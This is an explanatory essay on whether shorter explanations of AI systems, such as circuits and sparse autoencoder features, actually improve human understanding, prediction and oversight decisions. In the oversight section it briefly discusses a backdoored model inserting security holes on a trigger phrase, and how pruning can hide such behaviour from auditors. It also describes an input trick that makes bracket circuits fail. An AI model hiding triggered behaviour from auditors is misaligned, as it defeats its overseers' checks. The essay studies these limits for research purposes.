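# Do people understand compressed explanations of AI systems better?

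## Compression, circuits and what counts as understanding

A compressed explanation of an AI system leaves out or merges detail so that it takes fewer words, parts or bits. Any explanation a person can read has to be somewhat compressed, since the full record of what a large system computes runs to billions of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of AI systems, go further and use tools to search for the smallest set of parts, or the fewest active elements, that still reproduces what the system does. Many of them assume that people will understand the smaller description better.

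Whether that assumption holds depends on people as much as on machines. It matters because people act on these explanations. An engineer might read one and then accept a piece of code, keep looking for a fault or sign off a product, and a short explanation does not guarantee that the engineer will choose well.

Researchers began tuning explanations to be short for a practical reason. Training improves a tool in small steps and needs a score that can be recomputed at each one. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) point out that human ratings of clarity cannot serve as that score, because they are slow to collect and have no gradient to follow. Researchers therefore count active elements as a proxy for clarity. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar convention, also common, that smaller diagrams of a network's parts are "generally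 considered more interpretable".

### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from earlier neurons, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number, its activation. A language model turns pieces of text, called tokens, into lists of numbers, sends them through a stack of layers and produces a probability for every possible next token. Developers design a training process that adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples, rather than choosing them by hand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers can do this without understanding the resulting mechanisms.

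The same review defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. This definition is demanding, and it does not depend on how clear the explanation feels.

Single neurons are poor units for an explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns inside the network that stand for a concept, such as a topic or a grammatical role. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a feature's activity should predict when the concept is present, and turning that activity up or down should change what the model does with the concept.

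A circuit is a subset of a network's parts (nodes) and connections (edges) that, according to the researchers who propose it, produces a particular behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, describes a small and unusually complete example. The researchers trained models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero. One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Early in the network, one neuron activates at any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string,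 where it shifts the prediction towards the matching mark.

To check that these 12 nodes perform the task, Gao and colleagues froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation over the training data, so that those nodes carried no information about the current input. The circuit alone still performed the task almost perfectly, so it was sufficient. When they instead froze only the circuit's nodes, performance fell sharply, so the circuit was also necessary. Other researchers use activation patching, which replaces activations with those from a second run on an altered input (here, a string that opens with the other mark).

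Barez and colleagues define sufficiency as the circuit's score with everything outside it replaced, divided by the intact model's score. If the intact model scores 0.90 and the circuit alone scores 0.72, sufficiency is 0.8. Necessity is the fraction of the score lost when only the circuit is replaced. They add that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour. The quotation-mark circuit comes from a model built to be easy to take apart, so it makes circuits look better than they usually are.

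These tests measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes over a stated set of inputs and interventions. Passing on short Python strings doesn't show that a circuit is faithful on other inputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) separates behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also agree. For example, two programs can sort a list into the same order by different methods. A description of one would be behaviourally faithful to the other but would get its workings wrong.

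None of this yet involves a reader. Gao and colleagues measure interpretability mainly by the number of edges in a circuit, and the circuits in their sparse models are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. But they call circuit size "only a proxy", and they also interpreted three of the circuits by hand. They chose three that seemed simple, and each took a researcher roughly a day.

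### Measuring length in bits

Counting edges works for diagrams. A more general measure is description length, the number of bits needed to state something in a given code. The standard way to use it splits the description into two parts:

$$L(\text{data}) = L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data given model})$$

The first term is how many bits it takes to state a rule, and the second is how many it takes to state whatever the rule leaves open. "Model" here means the rule or hypothesis. When the data are the activity inside a neural network, the model in the formula is the explanation of that activity, which can confuse readers who are used to calling the network the model.

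Take a string of 10,000 binary digits in which 2,000 are ones, scattered without any pattern, much like an example that Grünwald uses in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. Here are three ways of describing it:

| Rule | L(model) | L(data given model) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones and zeros are equally likely | about 0 bits | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| One digit in five is a one | 14 bits | 7,220 bits | 7,234 bits |
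| The whole string, copied out | 10,000 bits | 0 bits | 10,000 bits |

Fourteen bits are enough to state how many ones there are, because 14 bits can distinguish 16,384 numbers. Given that rule, an efficient code uses log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, for each one and about 0.32 bits for each zero, for a total of 7,220 bits. The best description lies between the simplest rule and an exact copy. According to *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), a rule that takes more bits to state has to save correspondingly more bits on the data.

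Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and quite short in another, so the formula's L(model) term risks being arbitrary until someone justifies the code. This matters for human readers because the concepts they already know act as a kind of code, and the formula's code was not designed to match it.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the idea to sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a network's internal activity as a short list of active features. At one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, the raw activity for each token is 768 numbers, or 5,376 bits at 7 bits apiece. A typical sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active at a time. Each active feature costs 7 bits for its strength and about 14.6 bits to say which feature it is, for a total of 1,405 bits. (The shorter version loses a little, since it recovers 93 per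 cent of the variance in the original activity.)

The description with the fewest active features is not the one with the fewest bits. With only one active feature, the dictionary would need a separate entry for every possible stretch of text, and identifying the right entry would take about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues base the same conclusion on a larger figure, 13,993, which seems to come from multiplying two terms that their own formula adds, but the conclusion holds with the smaller figure too. "Shorter" therefore means different things in different papers, and a result about one kind of shortness may not apply to another.

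Short descriptions don't always help readers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding closely to compression, but they concede that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original file.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Researchers who test explanations on people measure one or more of four things. Preference is which of several explanations a person picks. Felt understanding is the person's rating of their own understanding. Prediction is whether the person can answer questions about the system or forecast its output. Researchers call this simulatability when the person forecasts an AI model's output, including its output after a change to the input. Decision quality is whether the person then makes a good choice.

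A second circuit helped Gao and colleagues predict when their model would fail. The model had to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sat inside another list. The circuit did this by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Because that average shrinks as the text grows, the researchers correctly predicted that long lists would cause errors. Barez and colleagues propose a similar test, which scores an explanation by how much more often people predict correctly with it than without it. They complain that researchers too often show how understandable an output is and pay less attention to whether it is faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations.

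Metro maps are an everyday case in which the four outcomes diverge. A metro map is a compressed explanation of a railway that drops the streets, straightens the lines and evens out the distances. In *Objective versus Subjective Measures of Paris Metro Map Usability* (2013), Roberts, Newton and colleagues asked people to plan awkward journeys across Paris with either the official map, which uses straight lines at fixed angles, or a version with smooth curves that Roberts had drawn. People planned faster with the curved map, by a medium-sized margin in the first experiment and a large one in the second. Yet their overall usability ratings for the two maps did not reliably differ, and 25 of the 40 participants in the second experiment said they would rather use the official one.

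Preference and felt ease were related, since people who stuck with their map had rated it higher, but neither was strongly related to performance. In the first experiment, the ratings didn't correlate with any objective measure. In the second, the only link was a modest correlation of −0.32 between rating and planning time, with people who rated their map higher planning somewhat faster. Roberts, in *Objective and Subjective Methods for Evaluating the Usability of Schematic Maps*, later described the general public's evaluations as typically uncorrelated with objective measurements.

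People can read a map correctly and still make a poor decision. In *Mind the Map!*, Guo (2010) analysed 18,894 London Underground trips on which passengers had a choice of routes. A route's length on the map had about twice as much influence on their choice as its actual travel time. Among people who rode at least five days a week, the ratio was still 1.69. The effects are small in absolute terms, and Guo had to infer which alternatives each passenger considered. Still, a passenger can like the tube map, feel sure of it, answer any question about which lines meet where, and take the slower train, because the map doesn't show travel time. Neither study measured all four outcomes in the same passengers, so the evidence that all four can diverge combines results from two cities.

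### Oversight decisions

The choices of most interest are oversight decisions, which depend on judging an AI system. Different oversight decisions require the person to know different things.

A programmer deciding whether to accept a bug fix from an AI coding assistant is judging one output on one input. They can make a mistake by merging a bad fix or rejecting a good one. An explanation that makes them more willing to accept every fix leads them to reject fewer good fixes but merge more bad ones.

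An auditor may need to find out whether a model that behaves well in tests behaves badly elsewhere, for example by inserting a security hole whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The usual search for a circuit starts from a known behaviour and inputs that produce it, and the auditor has neither. Seeking a shorter explanation may even make the hidden behaviour harder to find, because pruning removes whatever makes no difference on the chosen inputs. If none of those inputs contains the phrase, pruning removes the components used only for the hidden behaviour.

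A company's review panel deciding whether to release a new model to the public needs to know how it will handle inputs that nobody has tried, and often what it cannot do. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and they count showing absence among the cases where evidence from inside the model is most needed. They also describe that evidence as costly and often incomplete.

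Researchers disagree about how compression affects the people who face these choices. Some think people understand the shortest faithful description best, because finding it requires finding the regularities that govern the system. Sceptics answer that short descriptions mainly make people feel that they understand, and that this feeling can grow while their predictions and decisions stay the same or get worse. Others think the right amount of detail depends on what the reader already knows and has to do.

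## The case that the shortest faithful description is understood best

This view concerns descriptions that are both short and faithful, and its proponents don't claim that every short text is easy to understand. On this view, a person who knows the regularities that make such a description possible already has most of what understanding requires. A long description can be just as accurate, but readers have to find the regularities themselves.

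### Understanding as compression

Students who have just crammed for a logic exam can sometimes recite more facts about logic than their teacher. They may have memorised a derivation of twenty or thirty steps that the teacher never did. In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Wilkenfeld (2019) explains that the teacher still understands logic better, because the teacher remembers a few basic facts and rules of thumb and can rebuild the derivation from them. Wilkenfeld also knew a graduate student who memorised an entire proof to write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten one step in the middle, even a trivial one, he would have been lost.

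By Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. He measures the representation's size by its two-part description length.

On this account, compression should help people both remember and predict. A rule complicated enough to fit every past observation will also fit the random noise in those observations, so it tends to forecast worse than a shorter rule that doesn't try to fit the noise.

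An obvious objection is that people can compress things in ways that teach them nothing. Someone could shorten a proof by noticing a run of similar symbols, learning a quick rule for that run and memorising the rest by brute force. Wilkenfeld agrees that this would not help, but answers that his account is about people, so a compression counts only if a person could actually use it to reconstruct the information. That is a sensible answer, but if usability by a person is part of the definition, the definition gives no support to minimising bits or edges in a code that people don't use. Giving someone a compressed description also doesn't give them the ability to unpack it. For example, the logic teacher's few rules would be of little use to someone who had never written a proof.

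Any finite set of data fits infinitely many patterns, just as infinitely many curves pass through the same five points, yet people quickly settle on one. In *Simplicity* (2003), Chater and Vitányi propose a related psychological theory, that the mind prefers the pattern that gives the shortest description of the data. They cite two mathematical results in favour of this preference. Under quite general conditions the shortest description is also the most probable, given a particular way of assigning probabilities in advance, and predictions based on it are very likely to become largely correct as data accumulate. They also cite experiments in which people detected simple items more easily against a noisy background and remembered things better when they could find more structure in them.

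If people understand things by compressing them, an explanation that is already compressed should save them work. Chater and Vitányi point out two difficulties in testing their theory. The first is that people may prefer the simplest pattern but fail to find it. This counts in favour of compressed explanations, because a researcher with a good search tool can find the pattern and pass it on. The second is that the shortness of a pattern depends on how the mind represents it, and psychologists disagree about how it does so. This counts against compressed explanations, because a pattern that is short in the search tool's code may be long in the form the reader's mind uses.

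### Shorter rules are easier to learn

The best-known experimental support comes from Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000). Feldman asked people to learn to recognise a new species of amoeba from examples. The amoebas differed in three or four features of their nuclei, such as size, shape and shading, each with two possible values. People first saw every possible amoeba on a screen for 10 to 20 seconds, with members of the species in the top half and non-members in the bottom half. They then saw the amoebas one at a time, in random order, and pressed a button to say whether each was a member.

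Feldman measured the complexity of each species by the length of the shortest logical formula that picks out its members. Let *a* mean that the nucleus is large, *b* that it is shaded and *c* that it is round, and let a prime mean "not". Suppose that the species has four members:

$$a'b'c' + a'b'c + abc' + abc$$

Read this as "small, unshaded and not round, or small, unshaded and round, or large, shaded and not round, or large, shaded and round". It mentions features 12 times. But the first two members differ only in roundness, and so do the last two, which means that roundness makes no difference. The formula shrinks to

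$$a'b' + ab$$

or "small and unshaded, or large and shaded", which mentions features four times. Its complexity is therefore 4. A species containing all the small amoebas has complexity 1, and the worst case with three features and four members has complexity 10.

There are six logically different kinds of species with three features and four members. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins found in 1961 that people learned type I most easily, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI. Feldman's complexity values for the six were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match that order exactly. He then tested 215 people on 41 types in six families, and accuracy fell as the shortest formula got longer.

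Formula length and labelling together explained about half of the variance in performance (R² = 0.50). Within single families, length alone explained between 37 and 98 per cent, although two of the families contain only three types each, and a straight line fits three points easily. To vary the labelling, Feldman tested most types in two versions, with either the smaller or the larger group of amoebas as the species. People did better when the species was the smaller group. The two versions have the same complexity, so relabelling changed how hard the task was without changing the length of the formula.

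Later researchers found problems with the measure itself. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, reported that some of the formulas were not the shortest, and that the corrected lengths no longer predict the order of difficulty. Type III shows the trouble. Feldman gave it a complexity of 6, but it can be written as

$$a'c' + b'c$$

or "small and not round, or unshaded and round". That formula has a length of 4, the same as type II, yet people find type III harder. *Complexity minimization in rule-based category learning* raised a different problem: that 2007 study found that people do not always use the shortest available rule, even when they classify correctly.

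These corrections weaken the case for the exact law more than the case for the broad trend. *The logic of human learning* (Chater, 2000), a comment published with the original paper, called the result important but noted that it came from a "restricted domain". *Categorization Under Complexity* (Fass and Feldman, 2002) extended the idea beyond that domain to categories defined on two dimensions, some of them highly irregular, and description length again gave a good account of how well people learned. *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning* (Vigo, 2009) offers a different explanation of the trend, based on invariance, which is roughly how many members of a category remain members when one of their features changes.

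A more serious limit here is that Feldman's participants worked out a rule from examples rather than reading an explanation. He also varied the species they were learning. A species with a shorter formula is simpler, so the experiment shows that people learn simple things more easily than complicated ones. It did not compare short and long descriptions of the same species, which is the comparison that matters to someone explaining an existing network.

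### Describing a network in fewer bits

Interpretability researchers have tried both of these approaches. Some look for shorter descriptions of an existing network, and others train a simpler network.

In 2024, Ayonrinde and colleagues treated a sparse autoencoder as a way to send someone a description of a network's activity. They argued that the description with the fewest bits is more natural than the one with the fewest active features.

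Two features, A and B, might each be active on 10 per cent of inputs, independently of each other. An autoencoder can give each feature one dictionary entry, or it can add a third entry for "A and B together", so that no more than one entry is ever active. The third entry lowers the average number of active entries from 0.20 to 0.19, so a tool that only minimizes that number will add it. But it also lengthens the description from 0.94 to 0.95 bits per input, because the code must cover three entries. If A and B nearly always occur together, on 9 per cent of inputs, the third entry shortens the description to 0.60 bits. Most people would probably prefer the shorter description in both cases, wanting a name for a combination only if they met it often.

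An experiment with images of handwritten digits gave a similar result. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes and compared those that reconstructed the digits equally well. Autoencoders that used very few features at a time learned near-copies of whole digits, while those that used many learned small fragments. The one with the shortest description fell in between, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This fits the view, since a person might describe a digit by its strokes. However, the researchers judged the features by looking at samples themselves, and did not test whether other people could use them.

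"Interpretability as Compression" also requires independent additivity, which means that a reader can understand each feature separately and then combine the meanings, as with the words in "big blue bouncy ball". Without this property, a reader would have to keep track of how features interact, and thousands of features form millions of pairs. A code in which every feature changed the meaning of the others might be shorter but useless to a reader.

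Newer work casts some doubt on the need for autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that many of a language model's ordinary neurons, those in its multilayer-perceptron blocks, give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders. This finding doesn't show which description people would find clearer.

Another argument for short explanations is that they are more likely to be true. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) examine how researchers should choose between competing explanations of a network. They collect criteria from the philosophy of science and count a property as an "explanatory virtue" only if it is a reliable sign that an explanation is true. They consider simplicity one of the most important virtues for making this choice, and one of those that current methods neglect.

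Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity, which can rank the same explanations differently. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation. Conciseness is its description length, given what the background theory already supplies. Complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. They warn that parsimony treats intricate and trivial entities alike. An account of a circuit in terms of four attention heads is more parsimonious than one in terms of twelve neurons, even though each head may contain thousands of weights. Their case for simplicity is that a shorter explanation is more likely to be true, which would justify choosing it even if readers found it no easier to understand.

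### Training the network to be simpler

OpenAI took the other approach and changed the network, training weight-sparse models. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand is not zero. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says the project's "central research bet" is that a network with only a few dozen connections per neuron will be easier to understand. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small Python tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform each one to a fixed standard.

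Their bracket-counting circuit is probably the best example for the view. The researchers used it to predict that the model would fail on long lists, and that they could trick it by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. Both predictions were right, and the long-list attack also worked on ordinary dense models of similar ability, which the researchers had not simplified. The description gave them more than a feeling of understanding, because it led them to correct predictions about new inputs and even about other models, although they had built the models themselves.

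The circuits are also less self-contained than their diagrams show. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified account contribute another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace the bracket circuit without already knowing which task to look for.

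Sparse models are simpler, but they also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They also raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

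Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, checked whether the remaining weights have short descriptions without first picking a task. They switched off one weight at a time, found the places in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write candidate rules for when the weight matters. To test a rule, they switched the weight back on only where the rule applied. A rule counted as good if this recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance and switching the weight on everywhere else recovered no more than 25 per cent. The rule then had to keep working on new text.

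About 15 per cent of the sampled nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed. In the fairest comparison, between two other models with the same architecture, 9.6 per cent passed in the sparse model and 1.5 per cent in the dense one. So sparse training produces a larger share of weights with short, accurate descriptions, though most weights still have none. A language model wrote the rules and an automated test scored them, so it is unclear how much the rules would help a person.

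### When the shortest circuit is wrong

This case depends on the short description being faithful, and a search for the smallest circuit can find one that isn't. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeats the OpenAI work on simple English sentences. The author found that sparse models usually yielded smaller circuits, and that the circuits looked readable. The author then tried a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. It is somewhat reassuring that a sensible version of the task needed only about 10 nodes, but no circuit for the nonsense task should have existed.

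Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should complete with "him", to match the first name. In the sentences used for the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right on 81 per cent of sentences in which both people had the same gender, so it must have been doing something like matching the first name. Of the circuits found in 100 runs of the search, 77 did well enough on the original sentences to be kept, but many of these failed almost completely on same-gender sentences. They were short and looked clear, but they described a method that the model doesn't use.

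A defender of the view can fairly reply that these circuits are not counterexamples because they were never faithful. The post's author also blames the search method rather than sparse training. Part of the problem may be that the author set deleted nodes to zero to get smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average activation. The author later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, a circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have had about 100 nodes. The shortest *faithful* description may be much longer than the one a search finds, and a reader can't easily tell the two apart.

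### A condition under which compression must help

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give the most careful version of the argument. They separate what a network computes from the way in which someone divides it into parts. The computation stays fixed, and researchers are free to look for the division that is easiest to explain. They apply the two-part description length to the explanation:

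$$L(\text{computation}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{computation given explanation})$$

The first term on the right is the explanation's complexity. The second measures faithfulness as the number of bits needed to correct the explanation to match the network. Ordinary uses of description length minimise the sum of the two, because noisy data make the truth uncertain. A network's weights are fully known, so Gauderis and colleagues instead look for the least complex explanation that meets a minimum standard of faithfulness. They apply the standard to every part the explanation covers, which rules out an explanation that gets the right outputs from the wrong steps.

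The difficulty is in measuring complexity, because it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues get round this with an upper bound:

$$L(\text{explanation}) \le L^{\text{rep}} + L^{\text{int}}$$

Representation complexity, *L*<sup>rep</sup>, is the number of bits needed to state how the parts are connected and what each part computes. Interpretation complexity, *L*<sup>int</sup>, is the number of bits needed to relate those parts to concepts the reader already has. The explanation cannot need more bits than the parts, their connections and a dictionary from parts to concepts need together, because anyone with all three can derive it.

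Only representation complexity can be computed without a reader. In their example, a small network takes 64 input features and identifies an animal and its colour. Describing it takes 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire in the diagram. Drawn as a single block, the network has 256 weights and takes 2,096 bits. Divided into separate parts for animal and colour, it takes 1,824 bits, but a wire that contributes nothing to the answer still runs from the animal pathway to the colour part. Removing that wire and its eight weights cuts another 80 bits, leaving 1,744. The network behaves as before, and the diagram now shows clearly that the two judgements are separate.

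In this example the saving comes free, because the remaining parts are no harder to interpret. When they are harder, Gauderis and colleagues apply what they call the parsimony criterion. Going from a description M to a more compressed one, M′, shortens the total only if

$$L^{\text{rep}}(M) - L^{\text{rep}}(M') \ge L^{\text{int}}(M') - L^{\text{int}}(M)$$

In words, the saving in representation has to be at least as large as the added cost of interpretation. Imagine a network that sorts customers' emails, with two candidate ways of compressing its description. Version A separates it into parts that respond to refunds, delivery dates and angry language. Version B merges the same work into fewer parts, each of which responds to a mixture that has no name. The numbers are invented:

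| Description | Representation | Interpretation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,000 bits | 500 bits | 2,500 bits |
| Version A | 1,400 bits | 700 bits | 2,100 bits |
| Version B | 1,100 bits | 1,600 bits | 2,700 bits |

Version A saves 600 bits of representation and adds 200 bits of interpretation, so it passes. Version B saves 900 and adds 1,100, so it fails. A researcher who could measure only the first column would still choose version B, because its representation is the shortest of the three.

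Gauderis and colleagues then state that this mistake cannot happen if the code used to measure representation never gives a shorter length to a description that is harder to interpret. They call such a code comonotonic, meaning that the rankings by length and by interpretation complexity rise and fall together. Compressing a description then never raises its interpretation complexity, so the right-hand side of the criterion is zero or negative. The left-hand side is zero or positive, so the criterion always holds.

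The proof is correct, but its condition assumes nearly everything the view needs to establish. The condition is also stricter than the criterion. Versions A and B are both harder to interpret than the original, so a comonotonic code would have to make both longer, and neither would count as compression. To show that a code is comonotonic, someone would have to measure how hard people find different descriptions to interpret and check that the code ranks them in the same order. Gauderis and colleagues suggest giving shorter codes to descriptions that researchers expect people to find interpretable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones, but whether people do find those easier is the original question. They acknowledge that the code in their own animal-and-colour example does not meet the condition.

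A smaller gap is that the criterion concerns an upper bound, which can fall without the shortest possible explanation getting any shorter. If the shortest possible explanation of the email network takes 1,000 bits, it may still take 1,000 bits after the bound drops from 2,500 to 2,100. One route to the explanation has become shorter, which could still be valuable to a researcher who has to follow that route.

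### Explanatory optimism

Gauderis and colleagues expect concision and interpretability to go together, though they write that a concise description "is not necessarily easy for a human to interpret". They base this expectation on a conjecture from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the weak principle of explanatory optimism. Roughly, it holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system whose implicit knowledge is not too complex. The intuition is that a network must exploit the real regularities in a task to do it well, and people who think about the same task will often have concepts for those regularities. Compression removes the redundancy and makes the regularities easier to see.

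For some tasks, the shortest faithful description is plausibly the one people understand best. A network that closes strings correctly has to track which quotation mark opened them, a concept every programmer has. The claim is less obvious for tasks that people do badly or cannot do at all, where a network may rely on regularities that nobody has named.

Gauderis and colleagues reply that none of their formal results depends on the conjecture. A comonotonic code makes compressibility track interpretability by construction. If a particular network has no simpler interpretation, they argue, researchers will find this out when they try to compress it under that code and fail. They add that anyone reluctant to believe in explanatory optimism can treat it as a hope. If that hope turns out to be wrong, a code chosen to find interpretable parts is merely less efficient.

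This defence works for the mathematics because the theorems are conditional, and a conditional statement can be true even if its condition never holds. It does less to support the claim about people. Failed compression is a useful warning only if the code ranks descriptions as readers would. If the code gets the ranking wrong, compression can succeed but produce a description that readers find harder, as it does with version B, with no sign of a problem. An inefficient code adds some extra bits, but a reader given version B also loses the named parts that made the original usable.

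Gauderis and colleagues cite the sparse-circuit work as practical evidence that compression often yields interpretable results. That evidence consists mostly of circuit sizes, plus a few circuits interpreted by hand by the people who found them, so it cannot yet show that a code built on sparsity ranks descriptions as other readers would. Gauderis and colleagues also acknowledge that standard measures of description length assume unlimited computing power, which makes these measures a poor model of people. A reader may still have to do a long calculation before learning anything from a short description.

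## The case that short explanations make people feel they understand

Sceptics can accept that a short description of a network is accurate and still doubt that it helps the reader much. They suspect that people judge their understanding of a mechanism by how easily they can follow an explanation of it. A short explanation is easy to follow partly because it leaves out the hard parts. For example, a reader can trace the signal through the 12 nodes of OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit, from the opening mark to the closing one, in about a minute. They may then feel that they know how the model closes strings, without learning that the same components have dozens of other connections or having to predict anything.

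This argument relies on the psychological finding that people regularly overestimate their understanding of how things work and don't notice until they have to use it. Most of the evidence is not about AI.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, and then to write down how they work. They found that people overrate their understanding of how something works until they have to explain it, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

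In the procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, participants first learned to rate examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding on a scale from 1 to 7. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding again along the way, and their ratings dropped after they tried to explain.

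Rozenblit and Keil ran twelve studies. The first six showed the drop in ratings for devices, and the next four compared explanations with other kinds of knowledge. People who rated how well they knew a procedure, such as cooking pasta, did not lower their rating after writing it out. The drop was much smaller for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for film plots than it was for devices. These comparisons make it unlikely that people are just overconfident about everything, or that any test makes them more modest.

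Rozenblit and Keil's explanation is that people can check some kinds of knowledge more easily than others. Someone who claims to know the capital of Hungary can check at once by trying to name it. People are much less sure what a complete explanation of a zipper would contain, and most people have never had to give one. They may also know the names of a device's main parts and assume they know how each part works.

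The last two studies examined the causes of the illusion, which was strongest for devices whose mechanisms people can see. Someone looking at a can opener can often work out how it operates, and may then think they could explain it without the can opener in front of them.

This finding worries sceptics of compressed explanations most, because a circuit diagram shows a network's parts and names them. A reader who learns that an attention head "copies the signal to the end of the string" has a name for the part and knows what it does. The label makes it easy to overlook that the reader hasn't learned how the head finds the right signal.

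But that extrapolates from Rozenblit and Keil's study, which tested people on household devices. People based their first rating on what they already knew, and the only explanation they read was the expert's, near the end. Their ratings went back up afterwards, but the study did not test whether they could now explain the device.

### How well the finding has held up

Mills and Keil used the same method with children in *Knowing the Limits of One's Understanding* (2004). Second and fourth graders lowered their ratings after trying to explain devices but not after describing procedures. Körner, Schütz and Petersen's *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (2024) again found the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. Humiston's *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* (2023) found the same drop in ratings for political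 policies, with a much larger sample than earlier studies.

So the drop is real, but its meaning is less clear. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate six items, explain one, and then rate all six again. In the second and third experiments, a control group typed out a paragraph describing a bedroom instead of explaining an item.

| Experiment | Task between the two ratings | Items rated | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
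|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Explaining one item | The item explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Explaining one item | The other five | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 | Copying a paragraph | All six | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | Explaining one item | The item explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| 3 | Explaining one item | The other five | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| 3 | Copying a paragraph | All six | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

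People who tried to explain a zipper also lowered their ratings of how well they understood helicopters and, in the third experiment, snow and earthquakes. The usual account is that people discover a particular gap in what they know about zippers, which doesn't easily explain why their other ratings fell. Meyers and colleagues suggest that failing to explain something makes people feel more ignorant in general.

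A study without a control group will exaggerate the effect of explaining, perhaps by a lot. In the second experiment, copying out a paragraph lowered ratings about half as much as explaining did. In the third, people who explained an item lowered their rating of it by only 0.06 points more than the people who copied lowered theirs. Rozenblit and Keil's comparison with procedures partly protects their original result from this problem, because rating something twice should lower ratings of procedures too.

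Another objection is that the two ratings may measure different things. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, point out that "understanding" a zipper could mean knowing what it is for. They had 83 students rate their understanding of a list of devices and then explain a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. Some students rated their understanding in general, as in the original studies, and the others rated how well they understood the physical workings. With the more specific instructions, the illusion disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zipper.

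*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives an everyday example of the same ambiguity. A person pairing a phone with a wireless speaker may ask "How does this work?" when they want to know which button to press. An answer about short-range radio waves would not help them.

This objection explains some of the drop but probably not all of it. In their last two experiments, Meyers and colleagues told people before the first rating to consider whether they could describe an unbroken chain of causes from start to finish. Ratings still fell further after explaining than after copying. For the explained item in the second experiment, however, the difference only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, on a one-sided test.

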